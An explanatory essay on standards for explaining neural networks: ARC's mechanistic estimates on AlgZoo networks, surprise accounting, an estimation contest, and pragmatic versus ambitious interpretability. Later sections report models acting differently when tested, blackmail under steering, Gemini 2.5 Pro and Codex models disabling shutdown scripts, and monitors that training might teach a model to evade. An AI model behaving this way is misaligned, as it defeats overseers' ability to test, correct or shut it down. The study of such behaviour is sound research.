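The most useful step is to find an input or intervention for which the competing explanations predict different results. In the bracket-closing circuit, for example, very long lists distinguished averaging from counting. Researchers can check beforehand whether an experiment can tell the explanations apart by running it on a control network. If Stander and colleagues had first tried their interventions on a network trained on addition modulo 53, they would have known that the results they expected were not specific to cosets.

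Researchers can also limit the allowed maps before searching and explain why they chose that limit. They should report how the score changes as the maps become more complicated, and what the same search finds in a network with random weights. If the search scores as well there, the score is weak evidence of what the network learned in training. Choosing the simplest explanation that passes is not enough, because neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the explanations to one in the XOR experiments.

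If researchers still cannot distinguish between the rival explanations, they can claim only what those explanations have in common. For 45 of the 100 permutation networks, Wu and colleagues could not say how the neurons work together, but they could say that each neuron belongs to one representation and is nearly constant on cosets.

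## A worked case: small networks that find the second-largest number

A compact proof has to assume the worst about every approximation error, so it can fail to guarantee anything about a network even when the explanation behind it is right. ARC therefore asks researchers for a best estimate instead of a guarantee. In ARC's view, explaining a trained network means working out its accuracy or loss from its weights, rather than measuring them on sample inputs. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate.

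In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo to show how hard such estimates are to produce. The collection contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. It believes it fully understands one with 10 parameters and more or less understands one with 32, but not one with 432.

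### The network and its weights

A recurrent network reads a list one number at a time and uses the same weights at every step. It carries information forward only in its neurons' activations, called the hidden state. If h is the hidden state, which starts at zero, and x is the next number, then

new h = ReLU(W·h + U·x)

and after the last number

logits = V·h

U, W and V are tables (matrices) of weights. U has one weight from the input to each neuron, W has one from every neuron to every neuron, and V has one from every neuron to every possible answer. With d neurons and n numbers, the network has d + d² + nd weights.

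| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% |

The accuracies are for random numbers from a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Two neurons, set by hand

In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC wrote down weights that find it every time. If the two neurons are A and B, the weights amount to

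new A = ReLU(x − A + B)

new B = ReLU(−x + A − B)

The logit for the first position is A − B, and the logit for the second is B − A.

| Step | Input (2, 1) | Input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 0 |
| Read the first number | A = ReLU(2) = 2, B = ReLU(−2) = 0 | A = ReLU(1) = 1, B = ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| Read the second number | A = ReLU(1 − 2 + 0) = 0, B = ReLU(−1 + 2 − 0) = 1 | A = ReLU(2 − 1 + 0) = 1, B = ReLU(−2 + 1 − 0) = 0 |
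| Logits | First −1, second 1 | First 1, second −1 |
| Answer | Second position | First position |

After the network reads the first number, A holds the number if it is positive and B holds its size if it is negative, so A − B equals the number in either case. At the next step, A becomes the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B becomes the amount by which it falls short. Only one of them can be above zero, and which one it is determines the right answer.

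### From the weights to an error rate

The trained 10-parameter network works in much the same way as the hand-built one, with less tidy weights. To compare them, ARC rescaled the trained network's neurons. Doubling everything that goes into a ReLU neuron and halving everything that comes out leaves the network's output unchanged, so ARC could set the two input weights to exactly +1 and −1. All the other weights then had the same signs as in the hand-built network. Each neuron's weight to itself was between −1 and 0, and its weight to the other neuron was at least 1.

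Call the two numbers x₀ and x₁, and let D be the second position's logit minus the first's. D should be positive when x₀ is larger. As long as the same neurons stay active, D is a fixed weighted sum,

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. These coefficients change when a neuron switches on or off. If we plot every pair (x₀, x₁) as a point on a plane, the changes divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin.

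In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active at the end, and the answer is always right. The other two wedges contain the diagonal line where x₀ and x₁ are equal. Both neurons are active there, and a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

If a₀ and a₁ were exactly equal, the network would switch answers exactly on the diagonal. Instead it switches on a line tilted away from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian, and it gets the pairs in between wrong. For example, if the first number is 1, the network can be wrong only when the second is within about 0.0005 of it. There is one such sliver for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, so together they cover 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs drawn from a bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full turn is 2π radians, so the error rate should be

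(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The measured error rate is very close to ARC's estimate, which took a handful of arithmetic operations. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

### Surprise accounting

An explanation can match a network's accuracy simply by restating the network in full detail. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a measure that penalises this:

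total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts the explanation relies on but does not explain. The second measures how surprising the network's behaviour remains to someone who accepts the explanation. Both are measured in bits, and a yes-or-no check with equally likely outcomes adds one bit.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Its two halves feed into a final OR gate, which outputs TRUE if either half does.

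| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, so TRUE is likelier | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the last explanation, one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one or the other is always TRUE.

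Under this measure, even a lookup table is a good enough explanation if the network has memorised random facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

For the 10-parameter network, ARC counted 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in W was larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient was larger in each of the four outer wedges.
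- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the two diagonal wedges. This is 11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2¹¹.

The predicted error rate was nearly exact, so almost nothing was left over. ARC calls an understanding full when the total is as low as the amount of selection that training applied to the network. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would do this well, training applied 40 bits of selection. ARC considers 40 bits plausible here because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, but did not measure the figure independently.

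The count also depends on some choices about what to include. The 4 bits for the outer wedges look redundant. With only one neuron active, the ratio of the two coefficients is one of the weights in W, which ARC had already compared with 1, so 36 bits may be enough. In the logic circuit, counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely and that no other gate was possible. Researchers would need to agree on such choices before using the total to settle a close dispute.

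### Competing with random sampling

ARC's other standard is how close an estimate comes to the true accuracy for a given amount of computation. The rival is random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. If the true accuracy is p, an estimate from N runs has an average squared error of

p(1 − p) / N

For the 432-parameter network, 1,000 runs typically give an error of about 0.7 percentage points, and 10,000 runs give about 0.2. An explanation has to lead to an estimate at least this accurate without using more computation.

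A method might do well on one network by luck, or because someone has hard-coded that network's accuracy, 95.3 per cent, into it. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions. To do well, the method has to predict how each change to the weights affects the accuracy.

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable advice about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC has concentrated on this standard, which it generally expects to be easier to meet than full understanding as measured by surprise accounting.

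On the 32-parameter network, ARC only roughly matched sampling. ARC does not think checking wedges one by one would adequately explain a network this deep. Its researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates that needed different amounts of computation. They think they "more-or-less" have a full understanding of the network, but are less sure than they are for the 10-parameter network.

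They also used their analysis to build by hand a version that is 99.99 per cent accurate, compared with 98.5 per cent for the trained network. The hand-built version does not make most of the trained network's errors, so it cannot explain them.

### Reading five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter network is far too deep for this approach. Each of its 16 neurons can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although many cannot occur. ARC instead looked for neurons that hold recognisable quantities.

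After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to depend almost entirely on each other and the input. Their weights are close to −1, 0 and +1, which gives

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

If m is the value of n₂ + n₄ before the network reads x, then the new n₂ is m, because neither neuron can be negative. The new n₄ is the amount by which x exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't, so the new sum is the larger of m and x. Since m starts at zero, n₂ + n₄ is always the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds any increase.

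Three more neurons build on these two:

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

With exact weights, the list 3, 1, 5, 2 would give these values:

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, neuron 7 holds the gap between the latest number, 2, and the largest so far, 5, which is 3. Neuron 6 holds the same kind of gap but leaves out the second most recent number, 5. The largest number is then 3, so the gap is 1. Neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent number, 1, which was not the largest, so the gap is still 3.

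These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because the one that leaves out the largest number equals the second-largest, and the other nine all equal the largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten and uses them to reach 99 per cent accuracy.

The weights are good evidence for what these five neurons do. The hand-built network is weaker evidence about the rest of the trained network because it is larger, with 22 neurons and 726 weights compared with 16 neurons and 432 weights. It does not even show that a network of the original size could run the whole algorithm.

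ARC gives three reasons why its explanation is incomplete:

- The five neurons were easy to read because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other eleven have many more substantial connections.
- ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.
- The derivation treats approximate weights as exact. ARC has not tracked the resulting errors, which matter more for more complicated neurons. Neuron 1, for instance, depends on four other neurons that are themselves approximations.

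Because of these gaps, ARC could not use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. It invited other researchers to find a method that performs as well as sampling.

### A fit of 0.992

Readers on the forum LessWrong soon tried. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and found that the input each receives from the previous hidden state is close to

a·M + b·max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far and S is the second-largest. The coefficients a and b depend on the neuron and on how many steps ago the largest number appeared. The formula had an R² of 0.992, meaning that it explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, although this fell to about 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

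The formula goes beyond ARC's account because it covers neuron 8 and shows the second-largest number directly. But the reader acknowledged that it was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standard. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern, had not examined ten of the neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

An R² of 0.992 is a very good fit, but it still leaves a typical error of about 9 per cent of the quantity's standard deviation (√0.008 ≈ 0.09). An error of this size would not matter for most lists. But the trained network gets only 4.7 per cent of lists wrong, and many of these are probably close calls, where a small error can change the answer. We therefore cannot tell from the fit alone whether the network should be right 95 or 99 per cent of the time.

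Another reader, Martin Keane, set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent. This suggests that its errors come from interference by the other eight numbers. Almost every ablation Keane tried inside the network greatly reduced its accuracy, so the usual method of isolating a small circuit would not have helped much.

Keane also described how the hidden state encodes the position of the second-largest number. Someone replied to ask whether Keane could use this description to estimate the network's accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

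In response, Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once these are known, the remaining computation is linear and much easier to analyse. Three patterns explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the logits when the largest number came before the second-largest, and a single pattern explained 87 to 93 per cent when it came after. But this analysis did not estimate the accuracy. In June 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimation methods for trained networks as hard to design "even for tiny models".

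### Is an accuracy estimate the right test?

ARC asks for a difficult calculation of a number that anyone can measure in seconds because sampling gives the number without any reason for it. *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a function that takes n binary digits. Suppose an estimator has an argument that the function's average output is 0, but the function outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because the checks cover only those 100 inputs and it has no argument that the others behave the same way. If the function always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong, which shows that the explanation is missing something.

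Explanations are also more useful when failures are too rare to observe. Suppose a network causes a disaster only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total. According to Winer (2026) in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's long-term aim is to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce the estimate.

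An estimate is also an easier standard to meet than a proof. When estimating, we can assume that two parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection, much as we might expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros without being able to prove it. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, ARC produced estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the compact proofs' lower bounds. But an overlooked connection can make an estimate wrong without any warning, whereas it can only loosen a proof's bound.

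An estimator could meet ARC's standard without anyone understanding the network. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as "interpretability". Someone who wants an explanation that people can follow would need a further test.

Explanations that are correct but incomplete can also fail this standard. ARC's account of neurons 2 and 4 is almost certainly right, but it does not by itself give a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. The explanation of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small would also fail, because it leaves out the MLPs. Yet it correctly predicted that repeating the other name would cause more mistakes. Failing ARC's test is therefore good evidence that an explanation is incomplete, but weak evidence that it is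 false.

Some behaviour may have no reason that anyone can find. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a former visiting researcher at ARC, points out that some true mathematical statements have no proof, and that encryption can hide the reason for a program's behaviour from anyone without the key. The researcher, who once dismissed ARC's programme, now thinks it raises interesting questions but still expects any sufficiently general version of its central assumption to fail in such cases. ARC partly avoids the problem by letting the estimator use information from the training process. It is unclear how often ordinary training produces behaviour whose reason is so well hidden.

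### Networks with nothing to explain

Because trained networks are so difficult, ARC first worked on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks without running them. The researchers describe each layer's activations by their cumulants, which are the averages, measures of how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. They use the weights to calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

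For small enough target errors and a fixed number of layers, the method provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments used ReLU networks. With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

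The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with a typical error below 30 per cent.

These networks have learned nothing, so the estimator does not need an explanation of them. The results show that a mechanistic method can beat sampling, but not that researchers can explain a trained network well enough to beat sampling on it. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. The AlgZoo networks in this section are also recurrent, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than the ones it has solved, because they reuse the same weights at every step.

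In June 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve these estimates for random networks. Contestants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

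*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by the contestant jamesrahenry, surveyed the published entries. A simple method that tracked only averages and variation had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling, because small errors accumulated from layer to layer. The gain from the organisers' third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. Some contestants did better by combining mechanistic estimates with sampling. In one entry, a mechanistic estimate for a middle layer made sampling about 2.4 times as efficient. The contestants with the highest scores had not published their methods, so the survey may have missed the best ones.

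This shows how hard sampling is to beat, even when there is no learned structure to discover. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, because ARC already knew that its methods worked poorly in deep networks. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant-based methods more competitive.

ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic methods could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that this is false. They found methods that achieve this speedup for several problems, including estimating how often a random logical formula is true, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, that mechanistic methods can always at least match sampling,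 remains an open conjecture.

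## How much explanation each purpose requires

ARC's standard suits someone who wants to estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has seen. An engineer who wants to remove one known fault from a chatbot needs much less explanation. Researchers who disagree about when an explanation is good enough often have different uses in mind. Two opposing accounts of what the field should aim for appeared within about a week of each other in late 2025.

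### Judging an explanation by a task

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the pragmatic view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nanda helped to "fully reverse engineer" modular addition, but his team has since given up on doing the same for whole language models. They now start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and pick a proxy task, a smaller version of the problem that they can check on a current model. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and move to complicated ones only if those fail.

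A task can itself test whether researchers understand a model. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. A prediction about the model's behavior can also serve as a test. For example, researchers can show that a model blackmails more often when they steer it with a direction made from prompts about testing. Nanda and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than finding a feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested.

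Their experience with sparse autoencoders led them to this view. They spent much of 2024 on the method and reduced its reconstruction error, but could not say how a given error would affect anyone using the features. They learned more by testing the features on tasks. They had expected classifiers built on the features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether the model has learned any facts about a person or place.

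### Aiming for the whole mechanism

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal of fully understanding networks. Gao wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, as tested by causal scrubbing or something stricter, and descriptions of single features that are accurate enough for researchers to replace the real activations with values predicted from the description without making the model worse.

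Gao gives two reasons for asking so much. First, very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as in an honest model and one that is only pretending to be. Gao compares testing from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger that shows the program's whole state often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Second, future AI will probably differ a great deal from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of telling which changes would break it.

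Gao says the field is far from this standard. Existing methods score exactly zero on the strongest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Even in the weight-sparse models, randomly chosen neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Gao could settle for well-supported but fallible answers, but the commenter argued that the ambitious view would then be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

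### Putting a number on it

A third group wants a threshold. In 2023, a commenter on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* proposed that an explanation should account for 90 per cent of the "bits of optimization" that training applied to a part of the network. Roughly, a network rebuilt from such explanations should work as well as the original would have after 90 per cent of its training computation. Researchers should also be able to meet this threshold for almost any randomly chosen part, because they usually publish explanations of the easiest parts.

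This standard is far stricter than it sounds. The commenter expected it to require recovering well over 99 per cent of the loss, and estimated that the work on curve detectors recovered about 50 per cent of the loss and probably less than 10 per cent of the bits. OpenAI's large autoencoder for GPT-4 would also fail, because it reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the computation. The commenter estimated that an explanation that passed would need at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, for a model with a trillion parameters.

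In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate between ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), Greenblatt argued that an explanation should recover about 99 per cent of a model's performance. By his rough figures, an explanation that recovers less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance does no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Such an explanation might cover only what the weaker model could already do and miss GPT-4's dangerous abilities.

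Nanda doubted that anyone needs that much explanation. He suggested that the important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lie in a few places where only GPT-4 is right, and that much of the rest consists of many dull rules of thumb. Damage from ablation may also account for some of the measured loss. His best example of an explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 small that discourages the model from repeating earlier words. The explanation recovered 77 per cent of the head's effect, while a more specific version recovered only 30 to 40 per cent.

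Neither side could show what the missing part contained. An unexplained one per cent of the loss might involve punctuation or deception, and researchers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

### What philosophers add

Some philosophical work asks what kind of account should count as a mechanistic explanation at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give four conditions:

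- It is about the network itself, not the surrounding system, such as the software that picks words from the network's probabilities.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It traces a chain of causes from input to output, where a correlation would not be enough.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations too. A hand-built network can easily be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation to aim for. Even if they are right, the XOR experiments suggest that researchers may be unable to tell which of thousands of candidates it is.

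Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, lists virtues that make one explanation preferable to another. Precision measures how narrowly an explanation's predictions are concentrated. "The model will fail on some long lists" is less precise than "the model will leave out a closing bracket on long nested lists". Unification measures how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than it predicts each one separately. It is the average, over the data that researchers might see, of

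log [ P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E) · … · P(xₙ | E)) ]

where E is the explanation and each x is an observation. Suppose an explanation implies that a network handles single and double quotation marks with the same part, which has an even chance of working. Success on either kind of mark then has a probability of ½, and so does success on both. If the two were unrelated, success on both would have a probability of only ¼. The ratio is 2, so the explanation earns one bit for connecting them.

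Simplicity is harder to define. Researchers can measure it by the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could produce it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. ARC's surprise accounting is close to description length. For sparse autoencoders, counting active features does not penalize a huge dictionary, while description length does.

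A good explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit adds more accuracy than complexity. Adding an exception after every failed prediction can keep an explanation accurate, but each exception makes it more complex. Sparse autoencoders do poorly on this criterion because some of their features hardly affect the model's output, so researchers could change them freely. Circuits do poorly on unification because researchers usually study each one separately.

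These virtues help a researcher choose between two explanations, but the better of two explanations may still be too poor to use. An older distinction is more helpful for judging how far a single explanation has got. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, separates models that explain from three kinds that are useful without explaining, and interpretability has examples of each:

- A data summary describes the behaviour compactly. The five-number formula for the logits in modular addition is one, if we take it alone.
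- A sketch leaves out crucial steps or covers them with filler terms. "The neurons combine the two numbers" is a filler term.
- A how-possibly account describes a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, whether or not it does. A hand-built network is an account of this kind until someone compares it with the trained one.

Craver's example is the set of equations that Hodgkin and Huxley wrote for the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. The equations described the pulse well, but biologists explained it only later, as they discovered the parts that produce it. Adding detail can complete a sketch that is true as far as it goes, but it can't correct a how-possibly account, which may be complete and still false. Researchers often begin a sketch by describing behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises treating work on behaviour and work on mechanisms as rivals,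 because scientists need careful descriptions of what a system does before they can propose how it does it.

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for getting from an observation to a mechanism, all subject to the warning that results depend on how researchers measure:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Check that the network uses the information found in it.
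3. Work out what a part does, as well as whether it matters.
4. Work out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the first choice.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with an experiment on mice preparing to move. When neuroscientists briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern, but it did not when they silenced both sides. So either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which an experiment on one side alone could not have shown. Hu and colleagues do not expect every study to follow all five principles. Researchers can stop early if they limit their claim accordingly, and some uses need only a modest claim.

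### Matching the evidence to the use

| Use | Evidence that suffices | Tolerable gap | Fatal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known fault | The fix works on new cases, does little other harm and beats simpler fixes | Most of the mechanism | The fix works by changing something else |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Predictions made in advance come true where a rival account predicts otherwise | Parts that work the same way on old and new inputs | A different mechanism takes over on the new inputs |
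| Monitoring for a rare behaviour | Low rates of misses and false alarms on realistic cases | How the model computes the signal | The signal is absent in the cases that matter |
| Ruling a behaviour out | An argument that covers every way it could arise | Only parts whose effects researchers can limit | Any unexplained part that could produce it |

### Fixing a known fault

In Anthropic's 2025 alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent, so the tests could again detect misbehaviour.

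*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats this as an example to follow. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They understood very little of the mechanism, but this purpose did not require more.

They did have to know what else the change affected. If the direction also represented something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the 8 per cent instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. Subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the lack of such mentions was not enough to show what the change had done.

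Some faults can be diagnosed without examining a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it worked through a list of maths problems. Nanda's team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction. The explanation was good enough to fix Gemini, but the fix did not always work on other models, which is the weakness Gao expects in repairs of this kind.

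### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this makes it easy to predict the same mistake for other objects and labels, without understanding the rest of CLIP.

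Charbel-Raphaël objects that interpretability researchers usually explain a phenomenon after someone has found it by other means, as with grokking. An explanation that only accounts for known behaviour may have been fitted to that behaviour. The bracket-closing circuit is better evidence in this respect because it implied failures on very long lists.

An unexplained part of the model doesn't interfere with prediction as long as it does the same thing on new inputs as on old ones. Researchers can use the 26-head circuit for indirect objects to predict that a repeated name will cause errors, but the circuit reproduces too few of the model's errors to show which sentences the model will get wrong.

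### Monitoring for a rare behaviour

A monitor has to raise an alarm when something happens, but it doesn't have to explain how. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant suggested looking for neurons related to deception that become active when a model answers an innocent question. Another replied that training a probe for deception directly would be more effective. A probe can work even if the model never uses the information the probe reads, so Hu and colleagues' second principle matters less for a monitor than for a fix.

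A probe for detecting a rare behaviour must raise very few false alarms. Suppose a model deceives a user in one conversation out of 100,000, and a probe catches 99 per cent of these cases but also flags 1 per cent of honest conversations. In a million conversations, the probe would catch about 10 deceptions and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A good score on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work well for a rare behaviour.

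The examples used to build the monitor also have to resemble the behaviour it is meant to detect. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could pass its test perfectly and miss every strategic lie. Realistic examples are hard to make. Deception that researchers train into a model may be easier to find than deception that arose by itself, or harder if the model's makers are allowed to design it to evade the tools.

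A commenter on Gao's post warned that if developers use the alarm to decide how to train the model, training may favour versions that misbehave without setting it off. The commenter thought deeper understanding might be less vulnerable to this problem, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

### Ruling a behaviour out

To show that a model will never deceive anyone, researchers have to rule out every way it could deceive someone. Kästner and Crook point out that testing alone cannot do this because there are far too many possible inputs. They conclude that safety requires understanding how the whole system works.

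The sceptics in the 2023 debate doubted that even this would be enough. If an explanation leaves out most of a model's parts, the plan to deceive could be in those parts. Even if it covered everything, the parts might interact in ways nobody had foreseen, as the lines of a huge program can even when each line makes sense. One participant expected such evidence to shift the odds against deception by no more than a factor of ten. Someone who began by thinking deception 10 per cent likely would end up at about 1 per cent, which is useful but not a guarantee.

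Listing a model's features and checking each for danger has a similar weakness. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives the example of a feature that responds to guns, which might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising danger. The post also quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who notes that a model might have no plan to seize power while researchers examine it, and make one only when an opportunity came up. Similarly, a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

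Compact proofs avoid some of these problems because they account for whatever the explanation does not cover. But a guarantee of about 95 per cent accuracy, like the one proved for networks that pick the largest of four numbers, would not rule out a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs. Researchers also don't know how to get useful bounds for large models.

Researchers might be able to rule out something narrower, namely that anything outside a small set of variables has much influence on some later quantity in the network. Another commenter on the 2023 debate suggested looking for a set that almost completely determines that quantity. The match would have to be very close, perhaps 99 per cent or much higher, but researchers would not need to know how the variables produce the quantity.

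Nanda, too, now thinks that interpretability will not provide assurance of this kind. He told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he acknowledged that new training methods or large numbers of AI researchers could change this forecast. Finding deception is much easier than ruling it out, since one clear example is enough.

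### Where the views conflict

The pragmatic and ambitious views conflict most directly over what counts as progress. Nanda and colleagues want even ambitious work judged by its results on tasks, whereas Gao considers stricter tests of faithfulness a good enough guide. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that judging work by task results will push aside the pursuit of understanding. It argues that looking inside a model takes more effort than prompting it, so researchers who must always outperform prompting will keep only what improves the score. In the comments on the pragmatic post, another critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. A defender answered that most progress comes from small steps.

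Gao and Nanda's team also disagree about small models. Gao hopes researchers could use an interpretable version of GPT-1 to learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Nanda's team thinks that tiny models and even GPT-2 small are so different from current systems that a project on them needs an especially convincing link to a real problem.

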